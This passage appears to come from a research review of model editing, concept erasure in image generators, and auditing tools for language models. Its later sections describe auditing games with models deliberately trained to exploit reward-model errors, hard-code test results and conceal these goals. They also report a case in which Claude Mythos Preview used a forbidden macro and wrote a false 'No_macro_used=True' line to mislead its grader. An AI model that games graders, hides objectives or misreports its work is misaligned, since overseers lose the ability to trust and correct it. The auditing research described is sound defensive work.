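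We can apply all three methods to the same small example, using one layer for MEMIT, with C₀ as the identity matrix, and leaving out AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes:

| Key | Before editing | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit, protecting (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

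MEMIT compromises between the old and new facts. AlphaEdit inserts the new fact and preserves the protected key exactly, but it changes the output for the unprotected key (0, 1). Protecting that key too would leave no direction for the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room for edits, but it is still limited. The protection is also approximate in practice, because Fang and colleagues treat directions that the protected keys use very little as unused.

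After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edits should not affect, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's guarantee for protected keys evidently does not cover all the facts stored in the model.

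### Trying edits in KnowledgeDebugger

EasyEdit, an open software library, collects many of these methods. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) provides a graphical interface for seven of them. The user types a prompt, adds edits to a queue and switches each one on or off. For every layer, the tool shows the ten words that the logit lens ranks highest, along with the rank of the new answer, even if it falls outside the top ten. The tool can also run a causal trace, measure how much the weights changed and check whether the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

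Benz and colleagues demonstrate it with three case studies on GPT-2 XL:

- **An unnatural edit.** The unedited model completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a related word first appears among the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the model answers "Germany", which is already the top word at layer 24. Benz and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the inserted fact differently from one it learnt in training.
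- **A collapse.** They edited the model to place China on the continent of Antarctica. This single edit made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, 50 times higher. Earlier research had found that ROME can fail this way when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, because the denominator in its formula goes wrong and the weight change becomes enormous. Edits to "Sri Lanka" (more than one token) and to "Germany" in mid-sentence did no such damage, and a corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.
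- **Unstable tracing.** Causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

ROME searches for a value that pushes the model towards the word "Germany", so the first result is less surprising than it looks. The third result is more worrying for locate-then-edit methods because it suggests tracing can't reliably pick out a single layer.

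### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict how well an edit works, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits.

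For a particular fact, the layer with the strongest tracing effect isn't a better place to edit. ROME scored above 96% at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last. The original ROME experiments seemed to show that tracing finds the best layer to edit because they compared averages, and middle layers do well on average in both tracing and editing.

They still see value in tracing, because it helped identify the role of MLP layers and of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their explanation is that tracing is meant to find where the model carries the information, while an editor needs a place from which it can override that information. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute.

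This is a reasonable defence of ROME as an editing method, but it weakens the evidence about where facts are stored, because an edit that works at almost any layer could succeed at layer 6 even if the fact wasn't stored there.

### Testing edits under realistic conditions

Editing papers have often reported success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for correcting Llama 2 7B's wrong answers and found an average success rate of 38.5%. It attributes most of the difference to two features of the earlier tests.

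Tests of edited models can hide failures in two ways. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts each next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the program supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" even if the model would have written something else. The second is stopping the model once its output is as long as the correct answer. In a realistic test, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly wrote "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

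The following results are for Llama 3 8B. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, while GRACE and WISE store new facts in added memory modules. The last two columns show results from realistic tests after 1,000 edits made one at a time.

| Method | One edit, earlier test | One edit, realistic test | Edited facts after 1,000 edits | Unrelated facts after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
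| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

The sequential test puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because MEMIT was designed to insert many facts together and did best that way. But for 1,000 edits, no method exceeded 30% at any batch size that Yang and colleagues tried.

Tests that only compare probabilities can also mislead because they count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would write neither. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports results for MEND, an older method that trains a network to predict weight changes. After 1,000 edits, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 51.5% of cases, but the model wrote the new answer without the old one in only 1.8%. A model that had lost all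 knowledge of the subject could get about half of the probability comparisons right by chance.

Researchers have begun to use stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure and notes that one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of an answer.

### Do newer methods hold up?

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, on 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. Besides the usual tests, they gave the model multiple-choice questions that listed both its original answer and the new one.

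| Method | With teacher forcing | Free generation | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit usually made the model write the new answer but only slightly increased how often the model chose it in multiple-choice questions. AlphaEdit did only slightly better than RLEdit in free generation but far better on multiple choice. Gu and colleagues call RLEdit's pattern "surface compliance" and argue that such edits don't replace the model's beliefs. The results may only show that these edits depend on the form of the question, but that is still a serious weakness.

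Its edits were still hard to revise. When the researchers replaced the new facts with false ones and then tried to restore the new facts, the model chose the new facts 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first round.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main results after 2,000 edits, then tested the method with up to 10,000. On Llama 3 8B, the share of edited prompts for which the new answer was more likely than the old one fell from 99.3% to 49.0% after 5,000 edits, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on a broad knowledge test had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had become much worse at telling which requests to refuse. GPT-J's share also fell to chance at 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8% by 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether this recovery is real.

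In tests, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption about how a weight change affects the stream.

Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models often generated incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely bug in the original text-generation code, but avoiding it improved only the unedited models' output. They couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the code or the edits. The probability scores looked excellent throughout, so anyone relying on them alone would have missed the incoherence.

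### What else should change with a fact?

If an edit makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should presumably also change its answers about which country the tower is in and which landmarks Seattle has. ROME doesn't make all these changes. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

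*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that the goal of model editing is itself problematic. Editing research borrows from philosophy the idea of belief revision, which is how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. The right adjustment often depends on details that the edit leaves out. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the tower might have moved there or always have been there, and these possibilities have different consequences for Seattle. Some claims in editing datasets, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are also too vague to have clear consequences. And it isn't obvious that language models have beliefs to revise.

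The same paper proposes testing editing methods in a partly artificial world where the correct consequences of an edit can be worked out. Another response is to limit the goal to a few related answers that can be listed and tested, which may be all that someone correcting the name of a company's chief executive needs to change. This seems adequate for simple corrections, but it doesn't help with facts whose consequences nobody has thought through.

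### Editing, fine-tuning or a prompt?

Fine-tuning has often performed better than its early results suggested. In the test of 10,000 edits, ordinary fine-tuning got 69.6% of the facts right, well behind MEMIT but far ahead of ROME. FT-M, a variant of fine-tuning, was the best method in Yang and colleagues' sequential tests, averaging 40.5% across three models, but it erased most of the unrelated knowledge they checked.

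Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts that are too complicated for a single sentence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes many documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false fact as true. The target model is then trained on them. The documents can spell out the fact's consequences, whereas after an edit the model has to work them out itself. Without precautions, however, the trained model tends to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

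Putting the new fact in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when given a passage supporting it, while the model edited with AlphaEdit and given no passage chose it 79.4% of the time. Prompting isn't always reliable either. In the test where MEND did badly, a prompt-based method called IKE got the model to write the new answer only 0.4% of the time.

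Editing a fact into a model's weights removes the need to supply it every time, but contradictory text in the prompt can still override the edit. When Gu and colleagues gave the AlphaEdit model a passage supporting its original answer, it chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model given the same kind of passage. An edited model that looks things up in outdated documents could therefore easily return to the old answer. For facts that change often, it makes more sense to keep the documents up to date and supply the relevant ones in the prompt.

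## Do the same methods work on image generators?

The same methods mostly work on image generators, and researchers tried several of them on images first. ROME's formula, for example, comes from a 2020 method for editing image generators. The parts of a generator that a tool can inspect or edit depend on how the generator makes a picture, and most of this research has focused on two designs.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass through a stack of layers. During training, a second network tries to tell these images from real photographs, which pushes the generator to make them more convincing. Each of the generator's layers has a few hundred units, and each unit has an activation at every point of a coarse grid laid over the image.

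A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, removing some of the noise at each step. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Newer diffusion models use a transformer that treats small patches of the image like tokens. A tool can therefore read or change activations at each layer, patch and denoising step, as well as the attention between patches and the words of the prompt.

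### Switching trees off and on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units that stand for objects. They enlarged a unit's grid to the size of the image and kept only the area where its activation was above a threshold. They then compared this area with the areas that a separate vision model had labelled as trees, sofas and so on:

IoU = area in both / area in either

If a unit is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 120, and 60 pixels are in both groups, the score is 60 divided by the 160 pixels in either group, or 0.375. In a generator of dining-room images, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables varied in colour, shape and viewpoint.

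People who checked the labels found them fairly accurate. In one layer of 512 units, annotators largely agreed on a word for 201. The automatic method labelled 154 of these with high confidence, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels.

A match between a unit and an object is only a correlation, so Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also forced units to zero or to a high value in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Switching off 20 tree units in a generator of church scenes removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching tree units on elsewhere added trees that suited their surroundings. Switching door units on in a building added doors that matched it, but doing so in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect, so later layers can evidently override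 a change. In conference rooms, switching off the matching units removed most of the people and curtains, but tables and chairs only shrank.

The method could also repair a generator. It took about ten minutes to find 20 units that caused visible defects. Switching them off brought the generated images closer to real photographs, reducing a standard measure of the distance from 43.2 to 27.1, while switching off 20 random units made no difference.

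The researchers turned these interventions into a painting program, GANpaint. Each brush, such as "door" or "tree", is linked to 20 units, and the user's strokes switch those units on or off in the painted area. A later version, GANpaint Studio, let people edit their own photographs, according to MIT CSAIL's *Teaching AI to create visuals with more common sense*.

### Rewriting a rule

Unit switching can add or remove things the generator already draws, but it can't easily put them in new relationships. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) made such changes by editing the weights of one layer. As in ROME, the layer serves as a memory of keys and values. A key is the list of activations at one location, and its value is the small patch of activations that the layer produces there. Similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys,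 so changing the value for one key changes all of those places. ROME calculates its rank-one update directly. Layers in image generators include non-linear steps, so the program instead searches for the update that makes the layer return the new value.

A user can make these edits without knowing any of this. To put hats on horses, the user copies a rider's helmet from one generated image, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks a few more horses' heads to show where the rule should apply. About eight seconds later, the model draws horses with hats in new images.

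In a test on 10,000 church images, the edit turned 92% of dome pixels into spires. Fine-tuning all the weights converted 41% and changed the rest of each image far more. Editing domes into trees worked for 49% of the pixels, though a tree on a tower had presumably never appeared in the generator's training images.

The researchers also compared rewriting with unit switching. Their church generator sometimes drew text that resembled the watermarks on stock photographs. Out of 1,000 images, 64 had such text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 text units left six cases, all at the bottom. Switching off 60 left four but began to distort the pictures. The rank-one edit, which used one successful result of unit switching as its target example, removed all the text and changed little else.

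### Finding a word in the picture

Diffusion models take text prompts, so researchers can ask which part of an image a word corresponds to. The attention between words and image patches gives a rough map, but only for words in the prompt, and adding a word would change the image.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding concept tokens, such as "cat" and "sky", that receive information from the image but don't affect it. For each image patch, the method compares the attention layer's output for the patch with its output for each concept. If the patch's output is (2, 1), "cat" has (1, 0) and "sky" has (0, 1), the dot products are 2 and 1, and softmax gives "cat" 73%.

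They tested the maps on 4,276 photographs in which people had outlined the main object. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through the image generator FLUX, and gave the method the object's name along with some background words. The average overlap with the human outlines was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary attention maps. On photographs with several kinds of object, the figures were 51.4% and 27.0%. FLUX evidently represents where things are, but the test doesn't show that it uses this information when it generates an image.

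### Features for a red dress

Researchers can train an SAE on a diffusion model's activations much as they would on a language model's. Labelling the features is harder because an image patch has no next token. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly and averages their representations in SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in the same space. When a user types "red dress", the program finds the feature whose average is closest to the representation of that text. Subtracting the representation of "dress" first improves the results, because the search otherwise tends to return features for dresses of any colour.

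The program then adds the feature's direction to the activations, as in ordinary steering, but only at patches inside the outline of the dress. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits, covering 100 changes of colour, material, pattern and so on. These are the results for SANA-Sprint, a fast generator, with both scores multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | Closer match to the request, inside the outline | Change outside the outline |
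|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| Adding the difference in activations between the original and desired images | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| One SAE feature, after subtracting "dress" or its equivalent | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| One SAE feature, without subtracting | 26.2 | 164.3 |

The SAE rows come from the best of 15 SAEs. A single feature achieved 86% of the gain from the second method, which needs the desired image in advance. Prompting, which usually beat simple steering in language models, produced a slightly larger gain than the feature but changed the rest of the picture more than twice as much. This gives steering an advantage when someone wants to change only the dress.

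The gains are probably somewhat overstated, though, because SigLIP 2 both chose the feature and scored the result, and the researchers used that score to pick the best strength for each image. They also found that an SAE can look excellent but be nearly useless for this purpose. One reproduced the activations almost perfectly while using only 1.5% of its features.

Paint With Ember applies the idea behind GANpaint to a diffusion model. Users paint on a canvas to set the model's activations through an SAE. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts* also released the SAE.

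### Sliders

Artists often want to adjust one attribute gradually. A slider does this with two small trained matrices, A and B, that it adds to a weight matrix in an amount α that the user controls:

W = W₀ + αBA

At α = 0 the model is unchanged. *Concept Sliders* (2023) describes training such matrices on a few pairs of before-and-after images, which is useful when a change is hard to put into words. Other sliders learn from opposing prompts. *SliderEdit* (2025) notes that many sliders need separate training for each attribute, also change other attributes, or work less well when users combine several edits.

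*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) replaces the words with formulas. For instance, it measures lighting direction as the average brightness of the right half of the image minus that of the left. Training rewards the slider for changing this number by the requested amount and penalises changes in other measurements, such as saturation and contrast.

Chen and colleagues tested five slider positions on each of 553 prompts with the generator SDXL. The lighting changed in roughly the right order for 98.9% of prompts, compared with 33.5% for the older Concept Sliders method. The comparison somewhat favors their slider, because they trained it on nearly the same measurement they used to test it. But the result shows that a slider can be predictable when someone can define the attribute exactly. Nobody has a simple formula for "friendlier" or "more elegant", and even a slider for sharpness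 failed because the preview used in training was too rough for measuring sharpness accurately.

Combining sliders was less reliable. With two sliders, both attributes moved in the right direction 96.7% of the time, but only 45.2% of the images passed a stricter test that also limited side effects and errors in the size of the change. With three, the figures were 86.1% and 15.1%.

### Removing a concept

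Developers may want a model to stop imitating an artist's style, depicting a private person or producing offensive material. Prompt filters are easy to get around, so researchers have tried to remove such concepts from the model itself. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), fine-tuning can remove a concept thoroughly but usually requires separate training for each one. Closed-form methods calculate the new weights directly.

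Many of these edit the attention matrices that turn the words of the prompt into keys and values, because this is where the words influence the picture. Each unwanted concept c gets a harmless substitute c*, such as "painting" for an artist's name. A widely used method, Unified Concept Editing, looks for a matrix W that makes the following as small as possible:

sum of |Wc − W₀c*|² + sum of |Wp − W₀p|² + λ|W − W₀|²

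The first term replaces the unwanted concepts, the second protects a list of other concepts p, and the third keeps the new matrix close to the original W₀. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that the third term also ensures that the formula has a solution. This is much like MEMIT's compromise between new and old facts. If c has length 1 and there is nothing to protect, the solution gives

Wc = W₀(c* + λc) / (1 + λ)

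With λ = 0.1, the artist's name now contributes a mix of 91% substitute and 9% original meaning. A smaller λ removes more of the original meaning but lets other words change more.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE, a hybrid method, can remove up to 100 concepts at once but has to train a small adapter for each. It also notes that closed-form methods differ in how well they spare unrelated features. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that damage to unrelated features comes partly from adding a correction to the matrix, which can't be both precise and harmless.

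Image generators can often still produce concepts that have been removed. A model that no longer draws something when prompted with its name may still draw it in response to other inputs. This can happen when an edit only redirects certain words, because the layers that can draw the concept are still there. Such edits make accidental or casual use less likely, but they are weak protection against someone determined to recover the concept, especially if that person has the model's weights.

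### Judging an edit by eye

With an image generator, a user can see within seconds whether a door has appeared and whether the rest of the building has changed. Checking whether a language model has become more honest takes many conversations and someone to judge them. Researchers can also measure visible changes with little effort, as when they counted tree pixels in 10,000 images. They can confine an edit to one object by drawing around it.

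But an edit can fail even when the resulting images look right. An artist's style may disappear from every image the developer checks and still appear with another prompt. The measurements also depend on which categories the vision model can label. *GAN Dissection* found a unit that consistently drew white bars across the top and bottom of the image, but the unit got no label because the vision model had no category for the bars.

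Diffusion models also produce more activations to track. According to *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), they often run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. An image that takes 30 steps then requires 60 runs. A feature that matters in an early step may also not matter in a late one.

### Guiding a search for new materials

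Diffusion models can also generate things whose quality nobody can judge by looking. MatterGen, for example, generates crystals by gradually turning noise into a list of elements and an arrangement of atoms. Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* describes an attempt, with the company Radical AI, to make MatterGen produce more useful semiconductor candidates.

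The target was a band gap of 4–6 electronvolts, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity. A version of MatterGen was fine-tuned for this purpose, but only 15% of the materials it generated fell within the range. Just 6.5% were also likely to be stable, different from the rest of the batch and not already known. Pushing the model harder towards the target made its suggestions more alike.

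Goodfire trained a probe to predict the finished material's band gap from MatterGen's activations while the material was still partly noise. The search then used the probe at each denoising step:

1. MatterGen proposes a slightly less noisy material.
2. The probe predicts the band gap that the finished material will have.
3. If the prediction has improved, the program accepts the step.
4. If it has got worse, the program usually rejects the step, but sometimes accepts it so that the search doesn't get stuck. The worse the prediction, the lower the chance.

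The probe only reads the activations, and the program controls the result by choosing which steps to keep. This produced about 30% more viable candidates in the target range (Goodfire also gives the figure as 27%), with little loss of stability. A 30% increase would raise the 6.5% baseline to roughly 8.5%.

Goodfire calculated the band gaps and stability by computer but didn't make the materials in a laboratory, so some of the extra candidates may not work. Rejected steps also use computing time, which could reduce the advantage over simply generating more materials. Even so, the probe gave the search useful information about a material before MatterGen had finished generating it.

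## Do the tools help people and AI agents find faults?

Goodfire could measure how much its probe helped by counting promising materials. Measuring whether a tool helps anyone find faults in a language model is harder, because nobody knows how many faults the model has. Researchers get around this by training a fault into a model. They give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and compare how often they find it with and without the tool. Such an investigation is an audit, and the test is often called an auditing game.

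### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of human researchers looked for a fault in a model. The fault involved reward models, which imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The organisers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited mistakes left out of this second stage, so it had evidently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

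Three of the four teams had the model and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had no training data. After exploring freely, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain it and list others with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded. The key step was finding the few documents about reward models, after which a team could read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it.

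The best team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until it found one for reward-model mistakes. The organisers later put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search found the relevant documents just as well, so finding them did not require looking at the model's activations.

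The SAE did better when the investigation started from the model's behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some related to reward-model mistakes. Switching those features on and off confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Teams also got useful hints without looking inside the model. The model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, the continuation sometimes showed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. One game with four teams is too small to show which of these methods is best.

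### Replacing the teams with agents

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play instead, since they can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

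The SAE's success depended on its training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the documents about reward models but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the data. Such a search would be much less useful for a fault that doesn't come from a small set of incriminating documents.

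Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs, which describe activations in sentences, would work without those documents. They audited the same kind of model and trained both an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the original game. Listing the model's habits didn't count as success unless the auditor also established that the model had learned that those habits exploited known errors in reward models.

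Anthropic reports that agents with no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, while SAEs helped in neither case. But agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the documents about reward models, did well with search alone and gained nothing from NLAs. They even beat agents with the full data, which tended to assume that the fault came from later training and searched there first.

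The 12–15% success rate shows that an NLA can reveal a hidden motive without access to the data behind it, but the agents still failed in most attempts. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model mistakes, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. NLAs trained at a later layer produced descriptions of individual habits with no mention of reward models. Someone looking for an unknown fault couldn't tell in advance which layer to use.

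### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B to avoid relying on a single fault. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model to hide it.

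Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviour either with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or with 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the model on answers that concealed the behaviour. A stricter version of this training, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Before any concealment training, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those taught with conversations on about 9%. After the stricter version, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

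An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses. A judge model counted the audit as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. In the most successful black-box tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

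| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The model continues an answer that someone else has started | 51.6% |
| The same three, without helper | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
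| Petri | The agent reads reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares ordinary answers with ones steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is one of five white-box tools in the test, along with a second steering vector, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles. On the models taught with documents and given the milder concealment training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models taught with conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stricter concealment training, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

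The black-box tools' lead also depends on how the researchers planted the faults. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in over 80% of audits of models that had learned it from documents, probably because continuing a document is close to what they were trained to do. On models that had learned it from conversations and were strictly trained to conceal it, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

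White-box tools could still make a large difference in particular cases. One model was sceptical of specific laws on AI. In the version taught with documents and given the milder concealment training, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. It also found it in 15 attempts with each of two black-box tools with helpers. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed it.

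### Why good evidence didn't always help

Some tools produced clear evidence of a behaviour but didn't make the agent more likely to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents underused their tools. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Other agents relied on a tool too much. Those that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them used their questions to ask about ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agents then pursued these false leads.

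Agents also missed what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the results the tests expected. One of its active SAE features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent might use the same evidence better. AuditBench also came out before NLAs and didn't test them. AuditBench shows that researchers can't judge an auditing tool by its output alone, because the audit's result depends heavily on who reads the output and how much of it there is.

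### CHIVE: predicting the effect of a change

Auditing games use faults that researchers have planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for strange behaviour that had arisen by itself, using an automated system called CHIVE:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
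3. An agent changes the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers contained the error. The original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

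Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed change to the prompt, and had to estimate the probability that the change would make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. To keep the answers clear, they used only changes that had shifted the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The changes with little effect were plausible too, because the investigating agent had thought them promising enough to try.

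Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the scores were as follows (0.5 is chance):

| Predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

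No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more or fewer consultations, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The predictors did take the readings into account. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't. Most of these changes were towards "no effect", so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second.

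In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, although the user hadn't named a channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor that saw them concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it eliminated the behaviour, as the predictor with only the transcript had expected.

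The readings usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. The predictor needed the connection between them. Of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA explanations that the predictor read stated this connection for only three.

The result is fairly narrow. The predictors could only read activations, because steering the model or editing the prompt would have come close to running the experiment itself. The researchers also didn't test attribution graphs, which are meant to trace causes. The descriptions from Gemma's NLA contain a lot of made-up detail, and Anthropic's NLAs for Claude may be more reliable. Still, CHIVE is evidence against the idea that a description of an activation will generally explain why a model did something.

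### Use in real audits

Anthropic has used these tools in audits of new models before release. NLAs helped its researchers trace Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to faulty training data. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never stated that intent in its output.

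These cases are more realistic than a game, but they have no comparison group. Someone reading the Mythos script without an NLA could see that the line was false and might well have suspected the same motive. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards omit what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the tool added.

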